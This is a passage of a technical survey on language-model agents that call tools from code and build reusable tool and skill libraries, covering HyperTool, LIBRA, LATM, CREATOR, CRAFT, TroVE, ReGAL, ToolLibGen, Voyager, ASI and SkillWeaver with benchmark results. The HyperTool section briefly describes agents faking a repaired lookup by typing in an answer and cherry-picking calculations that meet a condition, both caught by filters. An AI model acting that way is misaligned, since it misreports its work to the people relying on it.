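The savings in practice are much smaller than in the billing example. On a project-management test with 75 tools, Anthropic found that calling tools from code reduced billed input tokens by about 38%, with no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, a customer service test where the agent makes only one or two calls per turn, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%, because the agent had to write scripts and start containers without saving any turns. OpenAI added the same feature to its models in July 2026. In OpenAI's *The builder's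 guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), the financial research company Rogo reports equal quality with 21% fewer input tokens. These figures all come from the companies that sell the models or from their customers.

Anthropic's 2025 post reports a much larger drop, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. But in that example the agent also stops loading descriptions of tools it doesn't need, which it could do without writing programs.

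OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends a program when the steps are predictable and the code can reduce the results to something smaller. It recommends direct calls for single lookups, for searches in which each result should influence the next step, and, by default, for actions that change something or need a person's approval. For example, if a program that emails twelve contributors crashes after the seventh email, rerunning it from the start will send seven people a second copy. OpenAI therefore advises developers to make tools safe to call twice where they can.

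Programs also create security problems that direct calls avoid. The developer has to run code that no one has checked, so the code needs an isolated environment with limits on what it can use.

### HyperTool: training small models to write the programs

Small models often fail when one tool call depends on another. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, scored 93.6% on a test of single calls and sets of independent calls, but 34.5% on a test where later calls use the results of earlier ones.

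In *HyperTool*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models to handle such calls in code. Their agent can directly call only one tool, HyperTool, which takes a block of Python as input. The code can call any of the given tools, filter the results and do calculations, and the block returns a single result. They instruct the model to put predictable steps together in one block, and to end the block when it needs to interpret a result before deciding what to do next.

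In one HyperTool example, the task is to find a café in Singapore where the driving time from one apartment building is as close as possible to the walking time from another. Working step by step, an agent looks up both buildings, searches for cafés, requests two tables of travel times and compares them, then repeats much of this with a wider search. With HyperTool, one block of code requests both tables for all the cafés, calculates the differences and sorts them. The best café was 1,812 seconds by car from the first building and 1,654 seconds on foot from the second, a difference of 158 seconds.

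Du and colleagues needed training tasks that required several tools, so they used GLM-5.1, a larger open model, as the teacher to write them. It started from a real thing, such as a company or a place, and called different tools to collect facts about it. It then turned those facts into conditions and wrote a question whose answer had to satisfy all of them. Because the conditions came from different tools or different kinds of data, no single call could give the answer.

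The teacher then solved the tasks with HyperTool. When a block crashed, a model tried to repair it, and a further check made sure that the new code still had the same goal. Without that check, a repair could "fix" a failed lookup by typing in an answer. The researchers filtered the finished traces in two stages:

1. They removed traces with malformed code, missing tool calls or errors that the agent never resolved.
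2. GPT-4o judged several times whether the tools' results supported the final answer, and a trace needed a majority of these votes. The judge also looked for cherry-picking. For example, an agent might calculate a share price increase in several ways and report only the one that meets the condition.

This left 10,422 traces for fine-tuning. The smaller model's final accuracy was 33.3% with both filters, 18.1% without the first, and 21.1% without the second.

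Du and colleagues tested the models on MCP-Universe, a set of tasks that use real MCP servers. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| CodeAct, no extra training | 20.9 | 25.5 |
| ReAct, trained on the same tasks | 20.9 | 24.2 |
| HyperTool, trained | 33.3 | 35.3 |

The most informative comparison is with ReAct, which calls tools one at a time. The ReAct models trained on the same tasks and with the same teacher as the HyperTool models, so HyperTool's lead of 11 to 12 points must come from the programs rather than from extra practice. The comparison with CodeAct is less fair because the CodeAct agents had no such training, and the two designs are similar enough that training might have closed the gap. The larger HyperTool model almost matched its teacher, which completed 36.6% of the tasks.

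The improvement depended heavily on the type of task. With HyperTool, the smaller model completed 62.5% of financial analysis tasks, compared with 32.5% with ReAct, and used 78% fewer tokens. It completed 18% of web search tasks, compared with 16% with ReAct, but used 60% more tokens. This fits OpenAI's advice, since a financial question can often be answered by fetching and comparing numbers, while in a web search each result affects what to look for next.

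Du and colleagues also tried letting the smaller model choose between ordinary calls and HyperTool blocks. It scored only 26.9%, so having two ways to call tools seems to have lowered its score. Even with HyperTool alone, about 44% of the blocks contained just one call.

The kinds of failure also changed. Crashed code or failed calls accounted for 8.2% of failures, down from 22.5% for an agent that called tools step by step. The share of failures in which the agent answered too early rose from 29.8% to 54.9%. Du and colleagues suggest that a compact result can make the model overconfident, so it skips necessary checks.

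### Finding the tools a program needs

A program can only call tools the model knows about, and a large company may have thousands. One solution is to let the model search for them. According to Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026), Cloudflare covers about 2,500 operations with two tools, one for searching and one for running code, and their descriptions take about 1,000 tokens. But in OpenAI's version, a running program can't search for tools. If the model overlooks a tool, it has to stop, load the tool and write another program.

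An agent can easily overlook a tool it needs because requests rarely mention every step. Someone who asks an agent to move an alarm doesn't say that the agent must log in to the phone first. A retriever like ToolLLM's, which looks for descriptions similar to the request, will find the alarm tool but probably not the login tool.

*LIBRA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out which tools depend on each other before any requests arrive. A language model reads each tool's description and proposes example calls, the values that other tools might reuse, and the signs of success or failure. LIBRA then tests possible links between tools in a sandbox, a safe, resettable copy of the system.

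For example, LIBRA could call `list_commits`, take an author's ID from the result and pass it to `get_user`. If that works, it resets the sandbox to the same state and tries `get_user` again with a made-up ID. If the second call fails, `get_user` needed the ID from `list_commits`, and LIBRA records the link. If the made-up ID also works, LIBRA doesn't treat `list_commits` as a prerequisite, although it may keep a weaker link if the two fields have similar meanings.

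Some tools depend on a change that another tool makes to the system rather than on a value it returns. To find these dependencies, LIBRA makes the same call before and after running another tool. For example, a call to move an alarm fails before login and works afterward, so login is a prerequisite.

When a request comes in, an ordinary retriever gives each tool *u* a score *s*(*u*) for its similarity to the request. LIBRA then raises the scores of prerequisites for the tools at the top of the list:

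*s*′(*u*) = max( *s*(*u*), [*s*(*u*) + Σ *s*(*t*)] / (1 + *n*) )

The sum covers the *n* top-ranked tools *t* that depend on *u*. If the alarm tool scores 0.85 and login scores 0.55 (invented numbers), login's new score is their average, 0.70. Averaging keeps a tool's score from rising just because many other tools depend on it.

In the real test, the alarm tool ranked first and login 28th, and LIBRA moved login into the top 15. In a chemistry example, a request for a molecule's property needed a tool that converts one chemical notation into another. The retriever ranked this tool 169th, and LIBRA moved it into the top ten.

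LIBRA raised recall, the share of required tools that the retriever returned, by an average of 7.9 percentage points across three sets of tasks. The gain was largest on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which a task needs about eight tools. Recall there rose from 28.7% to 40.7%. When an agent could search for ten rounds, the average gain fell to 4.5 points because the agent found some of the missing tools by itself.

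A recall of 40.7% still leaves out most of the tools an AppWorld task needs. LIBRA recovered 18% of the required tools that the ordinary retriever had missed on AppWorld, and it had found no link for 65% of them. The sandbox tests couldn't check every link. For example, sending a text requires a phone number from a contact search, but LIBRA had no particular person to search for, so the search returned no number to pass on. Li and colleagues measured only which tools were retrieved, not whether agents completed more tasks with them.

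LIBRA keeps only the links for later tasks. It can help an agent find both `list_commits` and `get_user`, but the agent still has to write the program that combines them.

### When to discard the program

OpenAI runs every program in a fresh environment and keeps no variables afterward. A HyperTool block can define its own helper functions, but they disappear when the block ends. Anthropic lets a developer return to the same container for up to 30 days, so files can survive there, but a program joins the agent's list of tools only if the agent saves it as a composite tool.

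If a question is unlikely to come up again, it's better not to save the program as a tool. In the billing example, the program costs about 0.6 cents to write at the prices above, and nobody has to test it on other projects, store it or update it when a tool changes. It can also be specific to the question. For example, if someone asks who worked on the billing project during a particular outage, the program can have the hours of that outage written into it. A mistake in a discarded program also affects only one answer, unlike a mistake in a saved tool.

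When the agent discards its program after a task, it also loses the corrections it made, which matters if the task repeats. If it adds a line to skip deleted accounts, next month's program will probably lack that line, and the agent will have to fix the same error again.

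## Writing reusable tools from example problems

To turn a single-task program into a reusable tool, a model has to decide which details will change from task to task and make them inputs. One problem gives few clues about which details will change, so many methods give the model several problems, or programs that already solve them. The methods below are all tuning-free.

### One tool for each type of problem

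The easiest case is a long run of problems of the same type. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for this, LATM, in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*. GPT-4, which then cost more than 15 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote one function for each type so that the cheaper model could use it on every later problem.

GPT-4 makes a tool in three steps:

1. **Propose.** It sees three problems with their answers and writes a general Python function that solves them. If the code crashes, it sees the error and tries again.
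2. **Verify.** It turns three more problems into calls to the function, and the software checks the results. If a test fails, GPT-4 can rewrite the call but not the function.
3. **Wrap.** The software stores the function together with the calls from step 2, which serve as examples.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then receives the wrapped tool with each new problem and only has to write the call. For `median_gap`, one example might pair the question "We released updates on March 1, 4 and 11. What's the typical gap?" with the call `median_gap(["2026-03-01", "2026-03-04", "2026-03-11"])`.

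Cai and colleagues tested LATM on six types of problem, with 240 test problems each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Problem | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no tool | GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4's tool | GPT-4, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put five objects in order from clues | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| Track objects as people swap them | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Close a string of open brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 |
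| Sort words alphabetically | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| Find a number from its remainders | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Find a time when everyone can meet | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |

A short algorithm solves each of these problems exactly, so the cheap model only has to copy the details into the function call correctly. On the bracket problems, even GPT-4 sometimes closed a few brackets itself before passing the string to the function, so it scored 87.5% with its own tool, less than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

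Making the tool was less reliable. GPT-4 produced a working one in three out of five attempts for the ordering and meeting problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed all five attempts on each of these and on the swapping problems, mainly because its functions were not general enough and might work only on the examples it had seen. In 60 trials, GPT-4 used error messages from the verification step to correct a mistake only twice.

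Real requests arrive with different kinds of tasks mixed together, so LATM adds a third model, the dispatcher, which compares each request with the list of saved tools. If a tool fits, the dispatcher passes the request and the tool to the cheap model. Otherwise, a stronger model or a person solves the problem, and the software collects such cases until there are enough to make a new tool. GPT-3.5 Turbo, as the dispatcher, picked the right tool about 95% of the time and was about 96% accurate at recognizing when a request needed a new one. But it only had to distinguish between a handful of very different tasks, such as sorting words and scheduling meetings.

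### One tool for each question

Qian, Han and colleagues (2023), in *CREATOR*, had ChatGPT write a new tool for every question. The purpose was to make the model think about the general method before dealing with the particular numbers. CREATOR has four stages:

1. **Create.** ChatGPT writes a general function with documentation, for example one that solves any set of three equations with three unknowns.
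2. **Decide.** It writes code that calls the function with the question's numbers and does whatever else the question asks, such as adding up the three solutions.
3. **Execute.** The software runs the code.
4. **Rectify.** If the code crashes, ChatGPT sees the error and corrects the function or the call.

The last stage can only catch crashes. If a function runs smoothly and returns the wrong number, CREATOR accepts it.

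On MATH, a set of competition math problems, CREATOR answered 59.7% correctly. ChatGPT got 53.9% when it wrote an ordinary program and could repair crashes as CREATOR does, and 57.2% when it wrote the function and the call together. So more than half of the gain came from writing a general function, and the rest came from writing the function and the call in separate steps. On TabMWP, a set of math word problems about small tables, CREATOR scored 94.7% and the best version with ordinary programs scored 87.3%.

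Qian and colleagues also put together 2,000 problems that existing tools and packages couldn't solve directly. CREATOR scored 63.8% on these, barely more than ordinary programs (62.0%). It reached 75.7% when the prompt described what the tool should do and what its inputs and outputs might be. This suggests that ChatGPT had more trouble deciding what tool to make than writing the code.

CREATOR normally uses each tool only for the question it was made for. To test reuse, Qian and colleagues prepared 100 sets of three questions that needed the same method in different settings. ChatGPT scored 63.0% when it made a new tool for each question and 78.3% when it was given a correct tool made for another question in the set. However, the researchers had grouped the questions and supplied a working tool, both of which an agent with a tool library has to do itself.

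### Building a library without filling it with duplicates

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CRAFT*, built a library in advance from training problems with known answers. Many training problems are nearly the same, so CRAFT picks a varied selection. Each round, it gives every remaining problem *r* a score:

score(*r*) = the highest similarity between *r* and any problem already chosen

CRAFT then adds the 100 problems with the lowest scores. For example, a problem with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to two chosen problems scores 0.9. Another with similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.5, so CRAFT would choose it first.

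GPT-4 writes a program for each chosen problem, and CRAFT discards the programs that give wrong answers. It then rewrites the rest as general functions, checks them and removes duplicates. Building the tool libraries for image questions, table questions and math cost about $2,500 in total.

To find a saved tool for a new problem, the model first writes a name and description for a tool that could solve it. The software then compares the new problem with the problems that the saved tools came from, the proposed name with the saved tools' names, and the proposed description with their descriptions.

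In one example, a stem-and-leaf plot (a table that splits each number into its tens and its last digit) shows how many actors appear in various movies, and the task is to find the smallest number. CRAFT found a function that gets the lowest value from such a plot, although the function's name doesn't mention actors or movies. The function returned the right answer, 22. CREATOR wrote a function from scratch for the same question, but it crashed because one row of the plot was empty.

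CRAFT's largest reported gains were on questions about images. On these questions, its average F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, was 43% higher in relative terms than that of the best earlier methods.

Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024), in *TroVE*, developed a method that needs no training problems or correct answers. TroVE starts with an empty library and works through a stream of questions. For each question, the model writes five candidate solutions in each of three modes:

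- In *import* mode, it uses functions from the library.
- In *create* mode, it writes a new function and uses it.
- In *skip* mode, it uses only the basic functions it started with.

The software runs all 15 candidates, discards those that crash, and finds the most common answer. It then picks the solution with the fewest operations among those that gave this answer. If that solution includes a new function, the software adds it to the library.

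Every 200 questions, TroVE deletes functions used fewer than ½·log₁₀(*n*) times, where *n* is the number of questions so far. At 200 questions the threshold is 1.15, so a function needs two uses to be kept. It needs a third only after *n* passes 10,000.

This keeps the library very small. On TabMWP, TroVE ended up with 10 functions, compared with 3,175 when the same model wrote new functions for each question. The model was CodeLlama-7B, a small open model from 2023. In the best of five runs with TroVE, it correctly answered 44% of the questions in GQA, a set of questions about photographs, up from 37% when it used only the basic functions. On HiTab, which has complicated tables, the score rose from 9% to 18%. On WikiTableQuestions, it rose only from 20% to 21%.

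Agreement among a model's answers is weak evidence that they are correct when the model is usually wrong. On WikiTableQuestions, about four in five of the answers TroVE chose were incorrect, but it could add functions from those solutions to its library as easily as functions from correct ones. Some entries in its math libraries only imported a function from a standard package, and later research found that TroVE almost never reused its math functions.

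TroVE's solutions were easier for people to check, though. Six people judged whether solutions to 100 of the table questions were correct. They were right about TroVE's solutions 87% of the time and took 17.5 seconds on each, compared with 77% and 25.5 seconds for solutions built only from basic functions.

### Rewriting many solutions together

A model that handles one problem at a time can't identify what its solutions have in common. DreamCoder addressed this by rewriting its solved programs, but its search required a special mathematical language. *ReGAL* (Stengel-Eskin, Prasad and Bansal, 2024) instead used GPT-3.5 to rewrite programs in Python.

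ReGAL starts from at most 200 solved problems in each subject. It groups similar problems into batches and begins with the batches whose questions are shortest. For each batch, it takes these steps:

1. GPT-3.5 proposes helper functions and rewrites the programs to use them.
2. The software runs each rewritten program. It keeps the program and its helpers only if the output matches that of the original.
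3. GPT-3.5 sees the failures and tries again.

Every few batches, GPT-3.5 also edits helpers that work in some programs but fail in others, and the software deletes helpers that mostly fail. For example, a `draw_triangle` function that always draws a small triangle will fail in a program that needs a medium one, so GPT-3.5 might make the size an input.

For each new problem, the agent receives up to 20 helpers whose names and descriptions resemble it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared this with an agent that had no helpers but saw the same number of worked examples. On Logo, a simple drawing language, the helpers raised CodeLlama-13B's score from 45.6% to 57.1%. On questions about dates, its score rose from 42.8% to 68.9%. On TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items, it rose from 18.8% to 26.9%. But the smaller CodeLlama-7B gained nothing on Logo, and CodeLlama-13B did slightly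 worse on TabMWP with the helpers.

The order of the problems mattered. When ReGAL processed its batches in random order, the Logo score on development problems fell from 55.0% to 36.3%. Short programs tend to contain the pieces that longer ones need, such as a single polygon in a picture made of many.

Agents also rarely used the helpers until prompted to think about which ones might be relevant. Even a correct helper didn't guarantee a correct program. In 13 cases, CodeLlama-13B solved a Logo problem without helpers but failed it with them. Seven of these failures came from mistakes in the code around the helpers, and four from calling a wrong or nonexistent function.

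### Merging thousands of tools

Writing new tools for each question produces too many to search effectively. *ToolLibGen* (2025) started with 103,000 solved math questions, from which GPT-5 wrote 175,000 tools. Many overlapped, and some had the same name but did different things. For example, one function called `get_root` might solve quadratic equations and another trigonometric ones. *ToolLibGen* merged the collection into 8,900 broader tools. It also reduced 48,000 science tools to 3,100 and 142,000 medical tools to 5,800.

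The process has three stages:

1. **Create.** GPT-5 reads a question with its worked solution and writes one or more functions. GPT-4.1 then tries to answer the question with them. If the tools don't help, GPT-5 revises them.
2. **Group.** GPT-5 sorts 1,000 of the tools into a tree of topics, such as physics and then motion. It extends the tree as it reads more tools, and assigns each tool to one of the narrowest topics.
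3. **Merge.** For each topic, a coding agent plans which old tools each new one will replace, then writes the code.

The coding agent often leaves things out when it merges many tools at once, so a separate reviewing agent checks the result. The reviewing agent has GPT-4.1 use the merged tools to answer the questions that the original tools came from. It reads each attempt and either passes the library or explains what to change. The coding agent then revises the code, for up to three rounds. If problems remain after the last round, ToolLibGen keeps the merged tools.

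One merged tool handles problems that use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence comes in. In one of the original questions, someone picks at random between a fair coin and one that lands heads 80% of the time, and then gets only heads. How many heads does it take before the chance that the coin is fair drops below 10%? After *n* heads, this chance is

*P*(fair) = 0.5ⁿ / (0.5ⁿ + 0.8ⁿ)

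The tool tries *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at 5, where the chance is 8.7%.

Another original question is how likely twins are to be identical, given their blood type and their parents'. The old tool worked out which blood-type genes the parents could pass on. The merged tool has no function for this, so the model has to supply the probabilities. Testing the merged tool on the original questions can miss such a loss, because GPT-4.1 may be able to work out the missing part without a tool.

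*ToolLibGen* reports its largest gains on the questions its tools came from. The fairer test used new questions in science, math and medicine. GPT-4.1 answered 57.1% of these correctly without tools. The unmerged tools barely helped, raising its accuracy to 57.2%, and the merged tools raised it modestly, to 60.6%.

The main reason was that the merged tools were easier to find. As the number of source questions grew from 1,000 to 20,000, the search found the right tool much less often in the unmerged library but continued to work well in the merged one. Among 50 remaining errors on math questions, the most common kind was GPT-4.1 relying on its own reasoning instead of useful information from a tool.

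### How the methods compare

| Method | When it makes a tool | What a tool must pass | How a later problem finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATM | Once per type of problem | Correct answers to three further problems | A dispatcher recognizes the type |
| CREATOR | During each question | Running without a crash | It doesn't, except in the transfer test |
| CRAFT | In advance | Checks against known answers | By similar problem, name and description |
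| TroVE | During a stream of questions | Agreement among sampled answers, then repeated use | The prompt lists the library |
| ReGAL | In advance | Same output as the original program | By similar name and description |
| ToolLibGen | In advance | A model can still answer the original questions | The model writes a search query |

Making tools in advance allows more checking, but it requires example problems that resemble the future ones. An agent can avoid that requirement by making tools as it works, but it usually doesn't know the right answer yet, so it has less to check them against.

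The most convincing way to check a function is to compare its output with known answers, but a few such tests don't prove much. A function that fails on one input in five will still pass three tests about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

Known answers are also harder to get for composite tools like `contributor_report`, which someone would have to test on a saved copy of the site's data. TroVE's method doesn't need known answers, but it runs 15 candidates for every question, which would be a problem if the candidates sent emails.

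### Old scores and newer models

The 2023 and 2024 scores come from models that newer ones have long since surpassed, so they are weak evidence of how useful these methods are today. The tests are also dated. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, report that step-by-step reasoning without tools now scores 96.8% on TabMWP, higher than CREATOR scored with tools.

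Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Wang and colleagues took the scores for TroVE's rivals from the CRAFT paper. In their comparison, CREATOR scores 81% on TabMWP, but Qian and colleagues had reported 94.7% for it, counting only questions with numerical answers.

Tam and colleagues reran three of the methods with the same newer model, Qwen3-4B, to compare them with their own training method. They tested them on ten types of reasoning problem, a harder version of TabMWP with up to 5,000 rows per table, and GQA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

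| Method | Reasoning problems | Large tables | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATM | 58.3 | 19.7 | 35.0 |
| CRAFT | 76.5 | 30.0 | 21.9 |
| TroVE | 55.9 | 36.4 | 21.4 |

Each method came first on one test. On the reasoning problems, only CRAFT improved much on the model's score of 55.7% without tools. With a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, LATM improved to 74.1% on the reasoning problems but fell to 0.7% on the large tables. Small technical details also had a big effect. TroVE scored only 40.6% on the reasoning problems until Tam and colleagues fixed errors in the grading.

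### What the tools are made of

Most of these tools are new code rather than combinations of given tools. ToolLibGen's tools contain formulas and sometimes only facts, because it instructs the model to store useful knowledge as text inside a function when there is nothing to calculate. It also forbids any public function in the merged library from depending on another.

Some tools do build on existing ones. Qian and colleagues describe a tool that calls an existing weather service and averages the temperatures, and another that makes three calls to two existing APIs. The researchers present these composite tools only as examples and don't measure how often such tools work. ReGAL's helpers for TextCraft combine the game's commands and check that the player has the right ingredients before crafting an item. CRAFT's tools for image questions rely on provided image models.

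The simplest example is `get_object_region`, a function from TroVE. It takes a photograph and the name of an object, finds the object with the given tool `locate_objects`, and passes the location to another given tool, `crop_region`, which cuts out that part of the picture. If the object isn't in the photograph, there may be no location to pass on. Deleted accounts cause the same kind of problem for `contributor_report`.

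## Saving combinations of actions as skills while working

An agent can make tools as it works, without a prepared set of example problems. When it completes a task, it can save the successful sequence of calls from its trace as a skill. This skill is usually a composite tool, because the calls are to tools the agent was given. The task has no known answer to check against, so a model usually has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

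### Voyager

The best-known system of this kind, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather raw materials and craft them into better equipment. The game has no fixed goal, but many items depend on earlier ones. For example, a player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. *Voyager* has GPT-4 play the game by writing JavaScript, without changing the model's weights.

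GPT-4 could call eight control functions. `mineBlock`, `craftItem`, `smeltItem`, `placeItem` and `killMob` do what their names suggest. `exploreUntil` moves the character in one direction until it finds something or time runs out, and the last two move items into and out of chests. GPT-4 could also call lower-level functions from a public package, for example to fish or sleep. The prompt included the code of most of the control functions, which also served as examples of how to write a skill.

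Voyager repeats this cycle:

1. **Choose a task.** GPT-4 sees the character's belongings and surroundings and the tasks it has completed or failed. It proposes a next task that is new but not too hard, such as crafting a particular tool. This is the automatic curriculum.
2. **Write code.** GPT-4 writes a function for the task, using the control functions and any relevant saved skills, and the software runs it.
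3. **Repair.** GPT-4 sees error messages and messages from the game, for example that it needs two more planks to make sticks, and rewrites the function.
4. **Check.** A separate GPT-4 prompt compares the task with the character's state and decides whether the task succeeded. If it failed, the prompt also produces advice for the next attempt.
5. **Save.** If the task succeeded, the function goes into the library. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on and may come back to the task later.

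The check uses only text. For instance, if the task was to kill a zombie, rotten flesh in the character's inventory counts as proof. The curriculum therefore avoids building tasks, because someone would have to look at the result to judge it.

When Voyager stores a skill, GPT-3.5 describes it in up to six sentences, and another model turns the description into a list of numbers (an embedding), as ToolLLM's retriever does with documentation. When a new task comes up, GPT-3.5 writes general advice on how to do it. Voyager searches the library using that advice and the latest messages from the game, then adds the five closest skills to the prompt. In a test of 309 searches, the right skill came first 80.2% of the time and was in the top five 96.5% of the time.

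Some of the saved skills call other saved skills. `smeltFiveRawIron` calls `craftFurnace` if the character has no furnace, then uses the given tools `placeItem` and `smeltItem`. It always smelts five pieces of iron because the prompt requires functions whose only input is the character. To smelt eight, GPT-4 has to write another function. In the billing example, a saved skill called `billing_report_since_november` would have the same limitation, because it couldn't be used for the payments project.

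A skill with a bug can also pass the check. The published code for `craftWoodenPlanks` looks for a log in the character's inventory. If it finds none, it mines one, but it still chooses the type of plank from the empty search result, so it tries to craft a plank with no name. The function works only if the character starts with a log, and the check covers only one run.

### What the library and the self-check added

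In three runs of 160 prompting rounds each, Voyager found an average of 63 different items. AutoGPT, a program that breaks a goal into smaller ones, found between 11 and 25. ReAct never found more than four. However, the other agents were told only to explore and get as many items as possible, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the library from that of the curriculum.

Comparing Voyager with and without its library is more informative. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds to reach each goal. All three runs succeeded except where the table shows otherwise.

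| Goal | With library | Without library |
|---|---|---|
| First wooden tool | 6 | 7 |
| First stone tool | 11 | 9 |
| First iron tool | 21 | 29 |
| First diamond tool | 102 (one run of three) | Never |
| Diamond pickaxe in a new world | 19 | 36 (two runs of three) |
| Golden sword in a new world | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket in a new world | 21 | 27 |
| Compass in a new world | 18 | 26 |

The library made little difference to the first wooden and stone tools, when it held few skills and the tasks were short. It helped more with iron and diamonds. For the last four goals, Wang and colleagues put the character in a new world with no belongings. Voyager needed about a third fewer rounds when it kept the skills it had already learned than when it didn't. The library also helped AutoGPT, which succeeded in four of twelve attempts with it and in none without it. These numbers are rough because each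 goal had only three runs.

The researchers also removed or replaced other parts of the system and counted the items it found:

- **No library.** Progress leveled off in the later rounds.
- **No self-check.** The number of items fell by 73%.
- **Random curriculum.** The number fell by 93% when the next task was a random pick from 101 items, many of them out of reach at that point.
- **Fixed curriculum.** A handwritten list of ten steps toward a diamond also did worse than the automatic curriculum.
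- **No messages from the game, or no error messages.** Each change reduced the number of items, but by less than removing the self-check.
- **GPT-3.5 as the programmer.** GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many items.

The 73% drop overstates how much the self-check protects the library from bad skills, because some of the drop must come from lost time. Without the self-check, Voyager had no signal to stop working on a task, so it spent four rounds on every task and could attempt only 40 tasks in 160 rounds.

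The self-check also made mistakes, such as failing to count spider string as evidence that the character had beaten a spider. Mistakes like this did little harm in Minecraft, because if the character died, the software revived it nearby with its belongings intact.

### Turning a browser trace into a function

The tools a web agent starts with are basic browser actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling. WebArena, a common test for such agents, has 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, the shop's management pages, a forum, a code-hosting site and a map. A program checks whether the agent completed each task.

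Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, built a web agent that saves skills as it works through these tasks. They call the method Agent Skill Induction, or ASI. In one of their examples, the agent opened the Marketing menu, clicked "All Reviews", searched for the word "satisfied" and answered "2". ASI turns such a trace into functions in five steps:

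1. A model judges whether the task succeeded, since the agent can't see the official score.
2. The software removes steps that caused errors, and a model shortens the agent's notes from an average of 88 tokens per step to 13.
3. The model writes one or more functions. Here it wrote `open_marketing_reviews()` for the first two clicks and `search_reviews(...)`, which takes the search term as an input.
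4. The model rewrites the trace to call the new functions, and the software deletes any basic actions after the last of these calls.
5. The software runs the rewritten trace, and the agent then finishes the task by itself.

Step 4 deletes the action that sends the answer "2", because otherwise the rerun would give the right answer even if both functions were broken. ASI keeps the new functions only if the model judges the rerun successful, the rerun used at least one of them, and every call to a skill changed the page.

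With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent completed 32.7% of the WebArena tasks without skills and 40.4% with ASI. An earlier method that saved written instructions without rerunning anything reached 36.3%. ASI also averaged 5.0 steps per task, compared with 5.6 without skills, because one skill call can replace several clicks.

It would be easy to conclude that code is better than text, but most of the advantage seems to come from the checking. Wang and colleagues separated the two on the shopping site:

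| What the agent saved | How it used it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked text | Read it in the prompt | 32.6% |
| Checked code | Read it in the prompt | 36.4% |
| Checked code, rewritten as text | Read it in the prompt | 39.0% |
| Checked code | Called it as a function | 40.1% |

Text based on checked code did almost as well as the code itself. Small differences here mean little, since the main results give 34.8% for unchecked text on the same site. The checks were also strict. ASI added skills in 15.6% of its attempts, compared with 31.4% for the earlier method.

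Callable skills helped more on longer tasks. On a task to change both the billing and shipping addresses after a move, the agent without skills used up its limit of 50 steps. With written instructions it took 27 steps, and with ASI it took four.

Skills learned on the copied sites sometimes worked on real ones. A function for finding products worked on the retailer Target's site. A function for sorting products didn't, because it selected an option from a drop-down menu and Target's site opens a sidebar instead. The agents usually noticed when a skill didn't fit a site and seldom tried to use it.

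In the billing example, ASI would write the function `contributor_report` from the trace of fourteen calls and replace those calls with `contributor_report("billing", "2026-11-01")`. It would delete the final answer, run the function and let the agent answer again from the result. This test would catch a misspelled field name. But if nobody on the billing project had deleted their account, the function would pass and then fail on the first project where someone had. Rerunning also repeats any orders placed or emails sent in the trace.

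### Practicing before the work arrives

ASI learns only from tasks that users give it. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) has an agent explore each website beforehand. The agent proposes and attempts short tasks that its library doesn't cover, such as identifying a pill by its color and markings. When a model judges an attempt successful, the agent turns it into a Python function.

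The agent then tests the function. If the function needs inputs, a model makes some up. The agent uses the test results to correct the code and records the results in the function's description. The pill function, for example, first failed because its instruction to click "Search" matched several buttons, so the agent changed it to pick out the right one. For `contributor_report`, testing on several made-up requests would be more likely to find a deleted account than rerunning the function once on the billing project.

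Zheng and colleagues gave the agent 160 rounds of practice and testing per site. With the resulting skills, GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena rose from 22.6% to 29.8%. The same library raised the much weaker GPT-4o mini's rate from 9.2% to 14.1%, so a strong model can make tools for a weak one, as in LATM. These scores aren't comparable with ASI's because the models and basic agents differed.

On 57 tasks from four real websites, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%. The rate didn't change on a car site, where the agent often used the skills to reach the right page but then failed the final steps.

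Zheng and colleagues also tried giving the agent the sites' official programming interfaces instead of its own skills. The agent's skills did about as well as the official interfaces on the forum and the shop, which have a small or moderate number of official functions, but worse on the code-hosting and map sites, which have many. So it makes sense to use an official interface if a good one exists and browser skills otherwise.

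Later in the practice period, the agent began writing functions that called earlier ones. One closed a pop-up and then applied two search filters, each with its own saved function. But good functions didn't help when the agent overlooked them or gave them bad input. Asked to save a hamburger recipe, it overlooked the function for finding recipes by type. When looking for cookies without nuts, it chose a suitable function but searched for "chocolate chip, -nuts", which returned nothing.

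### Counting calls that occur together

A simpler way to find combinations worth saving is to count how often they occur. *AgentSM* (Biswal, Lei and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that answer questions by querying large databases. The agents kept repeating the same early steps, such as opening a file of background information and then reading the database's schema (its list of tables and columns). They usually made only one tool call per step, even when the next call was predictable.

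AgentSM merges a sequence of tools *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ into a composite tool if

*f*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₖ) / *N* ≥ τ

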